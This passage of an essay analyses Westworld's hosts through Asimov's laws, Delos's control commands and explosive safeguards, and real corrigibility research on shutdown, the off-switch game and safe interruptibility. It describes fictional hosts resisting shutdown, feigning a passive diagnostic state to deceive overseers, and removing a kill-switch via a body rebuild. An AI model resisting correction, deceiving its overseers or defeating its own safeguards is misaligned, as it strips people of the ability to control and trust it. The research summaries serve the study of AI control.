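*The Naked Sun* takes place on Solaria, a planet where people avoid meeting face to face and robots do all the work. Bartneck quotes a passage about an attempt to kill Baley with a poisoned arrow. One robot poisons the arrow without knowing that the substance is poison. Another robot, which doesn't know the arrow is poisoned, tells a boy that Baley comes from Earth and then hands him the arrow. Neither robot knowingly breaks the First Law, because the murderer has divided the job between them.

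In Theresa's murder, Bernard is at first much like the robot with the arrow. He takes her to the cottage, apparently without knowing that Ford has sent him to fetch her. The killing itself is different, because Bernard can see what he is doing to her and does it on Ford's order.

Another scheme in the novel is closer to the massacre. A roboticist wants to put robot brains in warships, which would assume that other ships have nobody on board and could destroy crews while believing that they were only destroying machines. According to Westworld Wiki, Ford made the hosts register all humans as hosts, which removes people from the rule's protection in a similar way. Dolores, however, knows exactly whom she is about to hang, unlike the warships, which don't know that the other ships have crews.

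By *Robots and Empire*, the Solarians have gone further and told their robots that only people who speak with a Solarian accent are human. The robots can kill everyone else without feeling they have broken the First Law. In Clarke's account, this leads other robots to worry that the laws may be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". They decide to count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human.

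This is the strongest of the four parallels, because in both stories someone can change whom a safety rule protects without changing the rule itself. The parallel depends on the wiki being right about Ford. Delos couldn't easily copy the robots' solution, since even a DNA scanner identifies Bernard as human.

### What reviewers used the laws for

Reviewers had several reasons for bringing up Asimov, and their claims about him are not always accurate. Catalonia Today's *Westworld, the experience* begins with the laws and claims that Crichton adapted them for *Westworld*, which is doubtful. Crichton mentions astronauts and Disneyland in his own account of where the idea came from, and the film's best-known safeguard is a heat sensor in a gun, not a rule in a robot's mind. The article also calls the laws more or less the ethical basis of artificial intelligence, but Bartneck, who studies how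 people and robots interact, sets out to explain why hardly anyone has tried to use them in a robot.

Levinson's review also opens with the laws, in his own paraphrase, and places the series in the tradition of Asimov and Philip K. Dick, who often wrote about whether an android can have a mind. Levinson doesn't claim that the hosts follow the laws. He isn't quite right that Asimov invented the laws only to write exciting stories in which robots broke them. Speedy causes trouble by obeying two laws at once, and the robots with the arrow never knowingly break any. Levinson's description fits *Westworld* better, because its hosts do kill people whom the harm ban should have protected.

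The Playlist's review *HBO's 'Westworld' Is A Deeply Textured & Alluring Sci-Fi Series* observes that Asimov's rules cover only what robots owe to people, while the series is mainly about what people owe to the artificial minds they create. Even the Third Law, which protects the robot, is there to protect somebody's investment, according to Asimov's own explanation. A park whose hosts obeyed all three laws could still let guests shoot and rape them every day.

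The same reviewer asks whether hosts who learn of their creators' cruelty can be blamed for breaking Asimov's third law. This must be a slip, because the third law requires a robot to protect itself, and a host who fights for its life is trying to follow it. The reviewer probably meant the law against harming people, or perhaps the one requiring obedience.

For an article on Westworld, Penn Medicine asked Jason Moore, of the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Biomedical Informatics, what rights a machine might deserve if its conversation were indistinguishable from a person's. He suggested starting with the Three Laws. That is an odd place to look for rights, and the article seems to reflect this problem in its question about what intelligent machines get out of the laws.

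Moore then pointed to a revised set of laws. The first bars anyone from deploying a robot unless the people and machines together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third requires that a robot have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and doesn't violate the other two laws.

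The revised laws describe Delos's problems better than Asimov's do. The first makes the company responsible for what it releases into the park, so nobody could blame the disaster on the hosts alone. The second allows for the difference between a technician and a guest, which Asimov's wording doesn't. The article predicts that viewers will find the revised laws refreshing after seeing what happens to Maeve. But the laws would give her little protection. Although they let a host defend itself to some extent, they don't clearly stop staff from wiping its memory, unless wiping counts as a breach of professional ethics.

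Moore thinks people should treat an AI the way they treat other humans if it is capable of pain or love, so his view of Maeve's treatment doesn't depend on either set of laws. He also said he didn't expect anyone to create a conscious AI in his lifetime, so the question was not urgent for him.

### Robots that could quit

Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company that makes humanlike robots, offers the most ambitious alternative to the Three Laws. Carmichael interviewed Stephan Bugaj, who oversees the design of the company's robot personalities, for *Why Actual Roboticists Want the Hosts to Win in 'Westworld'*. Bugaj sides with the hosts. He says his company would make a robot that loves humanity and has good morals "but wouldn't necessarily allow itself to be abused". The company hopes its robots could one day quit, and Bugaj says it would fire Ford and maybe Bernard.

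Bugaj counts the Three Laws as a primitive form of consent, along with fail-safe systems, which he describes as a way of asking people whether they really meant an order. This stretches the word "consent" too far. A robot that follows the laws can refuse an order if refusing protects a human being, but not because it doesn't want to obey. Clarke concludes that the Second Law appears to require a robot to let people dismantle it if they tell it to. If Asimov's laws applied in the park, a guest could order Dolores to stand still while he shot her, and she would have to obey.

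Other writers have changed the laws in the direction Bugaj wants. In a 1990s trilogy of novels written with Asimov's approval, Roger MacBride Allen replaced obedience with cooperation and removed people's power to order a robot to destroy itself. He also added a fourth law that allows a robot to do whatever it likes as long as it follows the other three, so a robot under his rules could plausibly quit its job.

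Carmichael adds that Dolores will probably have to break all three of Asimov's laws to get out of the park. She would surely have to disobey, and she might have to hurt somebody. But she wouldn't have to break the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, since the same article describes her goal as saving herself. Carmichael seems to mean by "all three" that Dolores will have to defy her programming completely.

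Unlike Asimov's laws, Hanson's idea addresses what Delos does to its hosts. Carmichael reports that the company is giving its robots goals and beliefs of their own, and that it expects them eventually to consider how they feel before agreeing to something. The company had an interest in promoting its robots, and the interview includes no test of whether these plans worked.

Permission to quit wouldn't be enough for the hosts, because they would also have to know that they had a job. A host who believes she is a rancher's daughter and has never heard of Delos can't resign from it. If a technician explained the park to her, staff could erase her memory of the conversation that night.

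Delos also programs what hosts want. According to Christian Research Institute's *HBO's Westworld and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the show's writers want viewers to wonder whether programmers can make an artificial intelligence freely consent to commands. Teddy shows how difficult that would be, because if anyone had offered him the chance to leave, he would probably have said he had to find Wyatt first. Hanson would face a milder version of this problem with a robot designed to love humanity, which might put up with bad treatment for years because of that affection.

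## Voice commands that freeze, question and switch off hosts

Delos staff can make a host stop walking, stop crying or fall asleep by saying a phrase. In *All the Robot Commands Used in 'Westworld'*, Sarner collects the phrases from the first episode and remarks that they seem conversational until a robot shuts down mid-sentence.

### What the commands do

Westworld Wiki has a longer list that includes later episodes. Most of the commands on it have one of these effects:

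| Effect | Typical phrase | What the host can still do | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | "Freeze all motor functions" | Nothing visible, but it can probably hear | Probably what people say to it |
| Questioning | "Analysis" | Answer questions and follow instructions | Apparently nothing, once it is back in character |
| Suppressing emotion | "Cognition only, no emotional affect" | Think and talk calmly | Whatever upset it |
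| Sleep | "Deep and dreamless slumber" | Nothing | Nothing, or scraps that it takes for a dream |
| Waking | "Bring yourself back online" | Whatever its next mode allows | Depends on that mode |
| Erasing | "Erase this interaction" | Carry on as usual | Supposedly nothing of the conversation |

A frozen host doesn't even blink, and Joy says in the interview *Art of Darkness* that the actors held still without blinking. But the command covers only motor functions, and the host's mind seems to keep working. In the second season, Frame Rated reports, Dolores freezes Bernard during a conversation and then tells him that she is testing his "fidelity", meaning how closely he matches Arnold. She would have no reason to tell him this if he couldn't hear her.

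A host in analysis mode does nothing unprompted and often stares past the person questioning it. It seems unaware of the session once it is back in character. According to Westworld Wiki, Joy likened the mode to the human unconscious. The comparison fits the forgetting, but it fits the conversation less well because a person's unconscious doesn't answer direct questions in full sentences.

The philosopher Samir Chopra thinks analysis mode sounds more like psychotherapy. In *Westworld’s ‘Analysis Mode’ For Humans*, Chopra (2016) explains that therapists hope persistent, guided questions will make people more transparent to themselves. He adds that patients usually limit where the questions can go, whereas hosts in analysis mode obey unconditionally. Another difference is that a patient is supposed to leave with some insight, but Dolores goes back to the ranch with none because Delos keeps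 the answers.

The command about emotion may hide a feeling without removing it. When Dolores wakes in the laboratory, still panicking about the attack in the barn, Stubbs gives the command and her gasping stops at once. In the fourth episode, a man who looks like Bernard offers to go further and switch off her grief for her parents. According to Westworld Wiki's *Dissonance Theory*, she refuses because the grief is all she has left of them. He only makes an offer and respects her answer, so she isn't resisting a command. The ninth episode reveals that the man in these private sessions was Arnold, which may explain why he lets her choose.

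Staff put a host to sleep for repairs and for the journey back to its bed. Elsie tells Dolores, "Soon this will feel like a distant dream", before saying the words about slumber. Sarner takes this line for a kind addition of Elsie's, although Ford says it too. The line also describes a precaution, as Elsie says in "Chestnut" that Delos gives hosts the idea of dreams so that they will dismiss a memory as a dream if somebody forgets to wipe it.

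Arnold used the erasing commands to keep his talks with Dolores secret. He would tell her to turn off her event log, the file in which a host records what happens to it, before a session, or have her erase the conversation afterwards. Dolores eventually remembered the talks anyway, so the commands hide a session more reliably from Delos than from the host. Anyone allowed to use them can work on a host without leaving a record for colleagues to find. When Felix and Sylvester discover that somebody has already altered Maeve, they see that it was done in an unlogged session, according to AceShowbiz's *Westworld Episode 1.06 The Adversary*.

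### Who can give orders

In these scenes, a freeze command seems to work only if the host hears and understands it, accepts the speaker's authority, and has no higher instruction to ignore it.

Without a check on the speaker's authority, guests would often stop hosts by accident. One of the commands is "That's enough", which a father might say to his son during a gunfight.

Repair technicians such as Felix and Sylvester have little authority over hosts. They can shut hosts down and wake them on the operating table, but Felix needed a stolen tablet and his colleague's login to change Maeve's personality. Programmers such as Elsie can freeze a whole campsite, question hosts and adjust them. Stubbs, the head of security, can also freeze and question hosts. Bernard, as Elsie's boss, should be able to command any host in the park.

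Bernard can't control every host by voice. In "The Adversary", he finds Ford's secret family in the cottage, and the father attacks him and ignores his commands. Ford arrives and stops the father easily. PopMatters' *Maeve Ascends as More ‘Westworld’ Secrets are Revealed in “The Adversary”* reports that Ford then says "Turn the other cheek" to the little boy, whose face splits open to show the machinery beneath. Arnold built these unregistered hosts, so they probably never learned to recognise Delos's staff.

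The boy may still recognise Arnold's authority. When his greyhound turns up dead, he lies to Ford about it, then admits that he killed the dog because Arnold told him to. If the second account is true, somebody is using Arnold's authority, which nobody has revoked in the more than thirty years since he died.

Ford's own authority over the hosts has no visible limit. At lunch with Theresa in the fourth episode, he freezes every waiter in the restaurant without speaking. Den of Geek's *Westworld Episode 4 Review* notes that he also controls the workers in the field outside. According to Westworld Wiki, he can control dozens of hosts, including animals, by moving one finger. Theresa had come to talk about delaying his new storyline, and she leaves badly shaken.

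The field workers can hardly have been watching Ford's finger, so some signal other than speech or sight must have reached them, though the episode doesn't explain what it was. So spoken commands were never the only way to stop a host, and Ford, the park's director, could do it silently long before Maeve learned to.

Ford can also use phrases that only he seems to know. In the fifth episode, he finds Teddy exhausted and short of blood, and recites a line by Walter Scott, "Look back and smile at perils past". Teddy gets up, checks his gun and tells the Man in Black that it is time to go. Arnold also had a private phrase, which triggered his own killing. Both phrases would sound like quoted poetry to anyone listening.

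### The bomb in the neck

Every host has an explosive in its C6 vertebra, near the base of the neck, that detonates if the host leaves the park. This is Delos's last resort for a host that gets away from everyone who could command it. Nobody has to notice that the host is missing or speak to it, and unlike the freeze command, the explosive works regardless of what the host understands or whom it obeys.

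Before she tries to leave the park, Maeve learns that her spine will blow up outside it. Katherine recounts that in "Trace Decay", the eighth episode of the first season, Maeve tells Felix and Sylvester she knows this. She wants them to deal with it and to help her recruit an army.

They have to shut her down to do the work, and Sylvester sees a chance to get rid of her. According to Frame Rated, he tries to "brick" her, or make her permanently useless. He persuades Felix to help. Felix appears to switch her off, and Sylvester wants to throw her into the incinerator, but Felix has left her awake. According to Digital Trends, Felix has also removed the code that stopped her from hurting people. She cuts Sylvester's throat, then makes Felix save him by sealing the wound.

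The shutdown failed because Felix was fond of Maeve, and his colleague Sylvester couldn't tell by looking at her whether Felix had gone through with it.

According to Westworld Wiki, technicians can remove the explosive only by rebuilding the whole body with a new vertebra, and they do a full rebuild only when the old body is beyond repair. So Maeve destroys her body in the ninth episode. She persuades Hector to join her, and they have sex in a burning tent and die in the fire. Felix and Sylvester can then build her a body without the explosive, and it looks like routine work.

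That is a clever way around a good safeguard. The bomb works regardless of how intelligent Maeve is or how many permissions she has, but Delos put it in a part that its own repair shop replaces. A final inspection of each new spine by someone other than Felix might have caught the change.

Delos also programs a mental barrier into the hosts. In the finale, Hector reaches the lift to the train with Maeve but can't step inside. Maeve could have removed this programming, but she preferred to leave without him. Charlotte has ordered Sizemore to send Peter Abernathy out of the park with company data stored in his head, so management must have had a way past both obstacles.

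### When hosts don't listen

Stubbs finds out in the ninth episode of the first season that his commands can fail. He goes to investigate a signal that seems to come from Elsie's beacon and loses contact with the control room. Ghost Nation hosts surround him and do not respond when he gives them an order. International Business Times suggests that Ford may have set a trap for him, because Stubbs knew about Bernard's affair with Theresa and could contradict the story of her death.

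The second season offers a simpler explanation. Maeve's commands also fail on the Ghost Nation, and then on a samurai who captures her in a forest. Grubbs reports in *'Westworld' May Have Already Explained This Host's Terrifying New Power* that Sizemore tells her she is speaking the wrong language. Ghost Nation hosts speak Lakota and the hosts of Shogun World speak Japanese, so an order in English doesn't work on them.

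This would explain what happened to Stubbs, but as head of security he should have known which of the park's hosts he couldn't stop in English. The explanation also fits awkwardly with Sizemore's other remark, that all hosts have many languages somewhere in their code. Perhaps a host responds to commands only in the language of its current role. That would make the samurai more authentic, but most of Delos's English-speaking staff would be unable to freeze them.

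A third possibility is that hosts who know what they are might be able to refuse an order they understand. Marie Claire's *All the Most WTF Moments in 'Westworld' Season 2, Episode 7, Ranked* argues that Maeve can override most hosts because they don't realise they are hosts, and Akecheta, the Ghost Nation's leader, was one of the first to become conscious. If the article is right, Delos would have a much worse problem than a language barrier, which it could fix by translating its commands.

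A host can also hear a command, recognise the speaker and still disobey because it has other orders. In the staged demonstration, Clementine walks towards Stubbs despite the freeze command because Theresa and Charlotte wanted the command to fail. Two episodes later, Bernard has reprogrammed Clementine and thinks she will obey him. He gives her a gun and uses her to threaten Ford, hoping Ford will return Bernard's memories of Arnold. But Ford has kept back doors into Clementine's and Bernard's minds. He takes control of both hosts and makes Bernard shoot himself in the head after Ford has left the room.

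### Maeve wakes herself

Maeve first escapes a command while she is asleep. In "Chestnut", Felix and Sylvester are treating an infection in her abdomen, and she dreams that the Man in Black is coming for her and her daughter. She closes her eyes, counts down from three and wakes on the operating table with her body open.

Lippo, in *How Did Maeve Wake Up On 'Westworld'?*, traces the trick to earlier in the episode, when Elsie counted down from three to bring Maeve out of maintenance. Maeve wasn't supposed to remember the countdown, but she evidently kept it as a way to escape nightmares, and she recommends it to Clementine. Lippo concludes that hosts can remember staff commands and use them on themselves.

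Maeve may have learned the countdown from Elsie, which would mean that every maintenance session risked teaching the host how to end one. But knowing the countdown shouldn't be enough if only staff may use it. According to Snark Squad, Felix can't explain how Maeve wakes. In the finale, Sylvester reveals that somebody altered her programming to let her wake on her own, so somebody other than Elsie may have given her permission to use the countdown.

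From then on Delos can't rely on sleep, and before long it can't rely on analysis mode either. After Maeve kills the new Clementine, Bernard questions her, and she pretends to be in the passive state he expects. She fools him until he sees that her settings have been altered. In a later season she mocks the standard questions, and TV Tropes quotes her answer to one of them: "I would most assuredly hurt a living thing."

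### Maeve gives the orders

By the time Bernard decides to report her, Maeve has had Felix and Sylvester give her the authority to command other hosts. She tries it out in "Trace Decay" during Hector's raid on Sweetwater by making the lawmen shoot each other.

At this stage she controls hosts by talking, as staff do, although Digital Trends describes it as reprogramming them with her mind. Her orders go further than theirs usually do, because besides stopping or questioning a host, she tells it what happens next, and it does it. She no longer responds to the control room's commands, so it has to send a team to fetch her.

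When Bernard tries to get help in the ninth episode, Maeve freezes him. He doesn't know that he is a host, or at least no longer remembers it, and he learns it when he finds that he can't move. She orders him to send her back to the park and tells him to look for the truth about himself. Delos's system lets hosts give orders to other hosts. Bernard has done so for years as head of programming, a job he couldn't do if hosts had to ignore each other's orders.

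### Commands without speech

In the second season, Maeve no longer needs her voice to command hosts. This depends on the mesh network, a wireless link between hosts introduced in the season's first episode. Bernard tells Charlotte that every host is subconsciously connected to the hosts nearest to it, which lets them exchange basic information "like ants in a colony". Staff can ask one host where another is, and the question passes from host to host until it reaches the right one. Refinery29's *Was Maeve Mind Controlling Her Daughter On Westworld?* (2018) describes Bernard using the network to look for Peter Abernathy. Grubbs adds that the network normally keeps hosts out of each other's way so that storylines don't collide.

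In "Akane No Mai", Maeve discovers that she can give other hosts orders without speaking. A ninja is choking her so she can't talk, but when she looks at him, he lets go and drives his own head onto a spike. Sizemore says that this was no voice command, and she replies, "I think I'm finding a new voice." HBO's captions for the moment read "dreamlike whispering". Later in the episode, when the Shogun's soldiers are about to execute her, she turns them against each other without looking at them.

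Hosts don't have to hear silent commands to obey them, and the commands seem to reach a long way. Francisco, in *‘Westworld’ Season 2*, compares the network to wi-fi because it activates when hosts are close together. Yet in "Kiksuya", the eighth episode, Maeve lies half dead in the headquarters and talks to Akecheta through her daughter, who is miles away. The relay Bernard described would explain the distance, since each host has to reach only its neighbour.

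Some viewers found Maeve's control of other hosts over the network too convenient. In *Westworld S2 (show spoilers as it airs)*, a message-board thread, one viewer objects that she shouldn't be able to change a host's core programming this way, because technicians have to plug in their tablets to do it. Another answers that the tablets are wireless and that Ford used one to give Teddy his backstory. The second viewer is right about the tablets, since staff plug in a cable only when the wireless connection is down. It is still odd that Delos let a link meant for exchanging locations carry orders to commit suicide.

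In "Kiksuya", a technician tells Charlotte that Maeve has administrative access to the park and has been "reprogramming hosts on the fly", reading their code, changing their instructions and seeing through their eyes. Delos can't do this itself at the time. The Independent's *Westworld season 2 episode 8 ending explained* says that a copy of Ford in the Cradle, the server that stores backups of the hosts' minds, has kept the company out.

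Refinery29 has a better reading of Maeve's scene with Akecheta than the article, which also says that she makes him protect her daughter. The girl once saved Akecheta's life, and he had long ago sworn to protect her and her mother, so Maeve doesn't need to order him to. She had been afraid of him for years, but this time she uses the network to talk with him rather than command him.

### Whoever holds the permissions

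Like the loyalty setting, the commands are safe only if the people allowed to use them are trustworthy. Anyone with enough permissions can stop a host, question it, rewrite it or have it kill itself, and the host can't refuse an order because it seems strange. Once Felix and Sylvester had added Maeve to the system, it worked as well for her as it had for Ford, so she didn't have to break it.

The old relay that exposes Theresa's smuggling stands in an abandoned theatre, and nobody had been monitoring it, presumably because nobody thought it was still in use. Elsie finds that somebody else has also been using the system to give hosts new tasks.

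Delos might have limited the damage by separating the power to stop a host from the power to change what it wants. Many people need to be able to stop a host in an emergency, and a false alarm does little more than spoil a scene. The very few who need to change what a host wants could do it in a locked room, over a cable, with a colleague watching. A stolen freeze command would still be dangerous in a gunfight, but the thief couldn't use it to make hosts fight for them.

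A host can be frozen even when it is free of Delos. In the third season, Maeve is outside the park and no longer has a bomb in her neck when she meets Engerraud Serac, the man behind Rehoboam, who wants her to work for him. When she tries to attack him, he presses a button on a remote control and she freezes.

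## The freeze command compared with shutdown and corrigibility research

Serac's button stops Maeve's attack but gives her no reason to call it off. Researchers who want to keep advanced AI under human control worry about the same limitation. An off switch is easy to add to a machine, but it is much harder to build an intelligent machine that won't try to keep people from using the switch. Researchers still called this an open problem the year before the series began.

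They call the property they want corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper whose four authors include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, define an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They set four minimum requirements:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
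2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Maeve fails all four. She uses threats to stop technicians from reporting her, and she pretends to be in analysis mode when Bernard questions her. When she wakes herself on the operating table, she runs away, whereas a corrigible host would have told the technicians that their sleep command had failed. She also gets a new body without the explosive in its neck, so the rebuilt Maeve is harder to stop.

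### Why a machine would avoid the switch

Maeve has good reasons to resent Delos, but a machine could resist shutdown without any resentment. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that tries to achieve as much as possible of some goal. It will usually achieve more if it keeps running and keeps the same goal, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off or changing its goal. It has a reason to resist a change of goal even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different one, because it judges the change by the goal it has now.

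*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) responds to some people's argument that an AI wouldn't resist being switched off unless someone deliberately programmed it to preserve itself. It cites co-author Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that doesn't care about its own survival has to survive until it has delivered the coffee.

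Delos seems to have missed this point, since it treats self-preservation as one trait among twenty. If staff set Teddy's self-preservation score as low as the tablet allows, he would still believe he had to kill Wyatt before he could go away with Dolores, and he can't do either from cold storage. Any host with a core drive has a similar reason to stay in service, whatever its score.

Dolores illustrates the point about changing goals when she declines Arnold's offer to switch off her grief for her parents, because she judges the offer using the feelings it would remove.

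Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to program a weak system to stop when someone presses a button. Shutdown becomes a problem when a system is intelligent and independent enough to think about the button and the people who might press it. Most hosts never reach that stage, because they don't know that they are machines or that anyone can freeze them.

Writers on the series have discussed similar questions without using the vocabulary of corrigibility research. Conn asks whether people could control conscious machines. Hsu (2017), in *No 'Westworld' Can Contain the Real Rise of AI*, contrasts the park's isolated AI with real AI, which had already spread through ordinary life. Critics who explicitly apply the concept of corrigibility to the hosts are hard to find. The comparisons with Maeve and the other hosts are therefore interpretation and shouldn't be attributed to the researchers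 who developed the theory.

### What a frozen host shows

A machine may stop on command because it can't resist, because it has no reason to resist, or because it wants people to be able to correct it. An observer sees the same motionless body in each case, but the machines would act differently if the command failed. The one that had only been unable to resist would do whatever it had wanted to do, the one with no reason to resist would not take advantage of the failure, and the one that wanted correction would report it.

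A host that freezes on command shows only that it can't resist. The command stops its body, but its mind seems to keep running, and its goals don't change. Maeve's attitude to Serac, for example, stays the same while she is frozen.

Soares and colleagues argue against this approach. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a machine smarter than its makers might get around limits they thought were secure. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to offset the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would redesign the toaster so that it didn't get too hot.

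They have the same objection to punishing an AI for deceiving people. A penalty discourages certain kinds of deception but leaves the AI with its original reason to deceive, so it may look for behaviour that the penalty doesn't cover. They say programmers have made a mistake if they build a machine that conducts this search, even if the search fails.

Many of Delos's controls suppress motives that Delos itself created. It gives Maeve a child to love and a bold, stubborn personality, then relies on commands, an explosive and nightly memory erasure to stop her from acting on either. Each control can work for years without making her any less likely to leave once it fails.

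Hosts who are still in their loops have no reason to resist the freeze command only as long as they don't know about it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a safety technique called ignorance, in which engineers build an agent that behaves as if nobody will ever switch it off. Such an agent doesn't plan around the switch because its designers have left the switch out of its decisions, whereas a host merely lacks a fact that anybody can tell it. Felix ended Maeve's ignorance with just a conversation and a tour of the building.

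Hardly any hosts in the series want to be corrected. Bernard comes closest, because his job is to correct other hosts and he takes their faults seriously. But after he learns that Ford has been editing him too, he has Clementine point a gun at Ford to get his own memories back.

A reference page on the AI forum LessWrong, also titled *Corrigibility*, describes a stronger form of corrigibility in which an AI would rebuild its own shutdown button if someone destroyed it. The page leaves this out of the basic definition because people might prefer an AI to stay passive while they shut it down.

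### Paying a machine to stop

Soares and colleagues show mathematically that a machine rewarded for shutting down has an incentive to resist shutdown if the reward is too small and to cause it if the reward is too large.

Suppose a robot expects to earn 10 points by finishing its job, and it has a button that shuts it down. If it gets only 2 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, it gains by keeping people away from the button, as long as it loses fewer than 8 points doing so. If it gets 15 points, it would rather be shut down, and it may misbehave to get someone to press the button. If it gets exactly 10 points, it gains nothing by either preventing or causing a press. Researchers call this utility indifference.

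Maeve behaves much like the robot with the oversized reward. Most hosts don't remember dying, but Maeve does, and she gets herself killed on purpose to reach Felix and his tablet, and later to get a new body. Delos designed the recovery of dead hosts as routine maintenance and hadn't considered that a host might find it useful.

Indifference removes the robot's reason to interfere with the button, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to keep the button working. If the robot builds a second robot to help with its work, it has no reason to make the helper obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues therefore want a robot that shuts down when told to, doesn't prevent people from pressing the button, doesn't cause them to press it, builds only machines that also obey it, and otherwise does its job properly. They knew of no design that met all five conditions. The conditions are still used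 to state the problem, and Nayebi (2026) restated them in a paper for a January workshop on machine ethics.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio address that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The technicians in Crichton's 1973 film try this and die as a result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, which the indifference approach of Soares and colleagues had not provided.

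The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

An invented example shows how this works. Say the robot thinks that its action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20:

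- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, if the human always judges correctly, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot does best by waiting, because the human knows something it doesn't and waiting lets it use that knowledge. It doesn't have to be humble or afraid of the human to see this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

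The advantage depends on the robot's doubt and the human's competence. The same example with different numbers shows how quickly it can disappear. Switching off is worth 0 throughout:

| Chance that the action is good | How often the human decides wrongly | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | +6 |
| 60% | 10% of the time | −2 | +4.6 |
| 60% | Half the time | −2 | −1 |
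| 95% | Never | +8.5 | +9.5 |
| 95% | 10% of the time | +8.5 | +8.45 |
| 100% | Never | +10 | +10 |
| 100% | 10% of the time | +10 | +9 |

A very unsure robot still benefits from consulting a human who makes occasional mistakes, but a robot that is 95 percent sure its action is good does slightly better by ignoring the same human. Once the robot is certain, consulting a perfect human adds nothing, and consulting one who makes any mistakes leads to worse results on average. If the human's decision is no better than a coin toss, waiting for it never beats the better of the robot's other two choices.

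Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people are less likely to get a decision wrong when more is at stake, but the same two quantities still trade off. In their example, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car has a clear objective and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* concludes that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command if it expects the human to choose badly.

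### What the game makes of Maeve

Maeve is certain that finding her daughter is good. This puts her at the bottom of the table, where asking staff for permission can't improve her decision and may well ruin it. She also has reason to think Delos's staff are poor judges, much like the toddler in the car. They separated her from the girl, gave the girl another mother, and nearly decommissioned Maeve over a run of failures with customers.

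But making Maeve less certain wouldn't turn her into the robot in the game, which wants what the human wants and is unsure only about what that is. Maeve wants her daughter, and would still want her if somebody proved that the search was bad for Delos. If staff could reduce her confidence, she might start to wonder whether the girl was better off with her new mother, but she would have no more reason than before to ask a technician.

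Maeve does change her mind about what to do for the girl. At the end of the second season, she lets the girl run into a refuge for hosts without her. That takes some willingness to put her own wishes second, but she makes the decision herself, with no involvement from Delos.

Delos could hardly have sold guests a host built like the robot in the off-switch game. A mother who stopped during a raid to check whether she should protect her child would seem very odd to them. Delos wants characters who are sure of what they love, but that certainty gives the hosts little reason to accept correction about it.

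Uncertainty may not be enough to make a machine accept shutdown, even if it does want to please people. Soares and colleagues had raised this objection a year before the off-switch paper. They imagine an AI that has to give all humans as much inner satisfaction as possible and isn't sure how. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, it will learn from being told they are dissatisfied. Instead it studies whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists anyone who tries to stop the drugging by turning it off.

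The AI in this story is uncertain about which drug works best, but never questions whether satisfaction is the right goal. A host built to please guests could have the same fault. It might pay close attention to whether a guest preferred a gunfight or a romance and still regard a technician who wanted to close the park as an obstacle to the guest's enjoyment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. They keep their game simple, with one human and one robot, and leave out the cost of disabling the switch and any uncertainty the human has about the robot's plans. They also assume that the robot already aims to serve the human's interests, which wasn't true of most of Delos's hosts by the second season.

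### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

The game covers a single decision, but a machine that learns from experience may face the switch many times and can learn from what happened before. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent this in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward.

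"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, which is higher because its owners care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for a box outside to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though the people shutting it down only meant to keep it dry.

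Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. LessWrong's page *Interruptibility* likewise states that an interrupted agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions". Otherwise it could learn to avoid the places where people tend to stop it, or to disable the button.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes a solution in two parts. First, it builds the interruption into the robot's behaviour instead of treating it as an event in the robot's surroundings. When an operator sends the signal, substitute instructions, such as "step back from the cliff" or "stop moving", temporarily take over. Second, the paper examines how the robot learns from what follows.

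The second part depends on a difference between two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the program will take the best available action next. It does this even if an operator then forces a different action, so the interruption doesn't distort the estimate. Sarsa bases the estimate on the action the program actually takes next, forced or not, so the program can learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard mathematical assumptions, and they show that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too.

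The result holds only "in the limit", so interruptions may bias the robot's choices for a while before the effect fades. The probability that the signal takes effect also has to rise gradually towards certainty, because a robot that operators always stopped at the same point would never find out what lay beyond it. Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the robot already has the right rewards, whereas Soares and colleagues were worried about getting those rewards wrong.

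The paper also says that the robot should respond only to interruption signals its designers specify, such as a digitally signed message, so that not just anybody can interrupt it at any time. A phrase that anyone in the park might say would be a poor signal, although Delos does seem to check who is speaking.

### Wiping the memory instead
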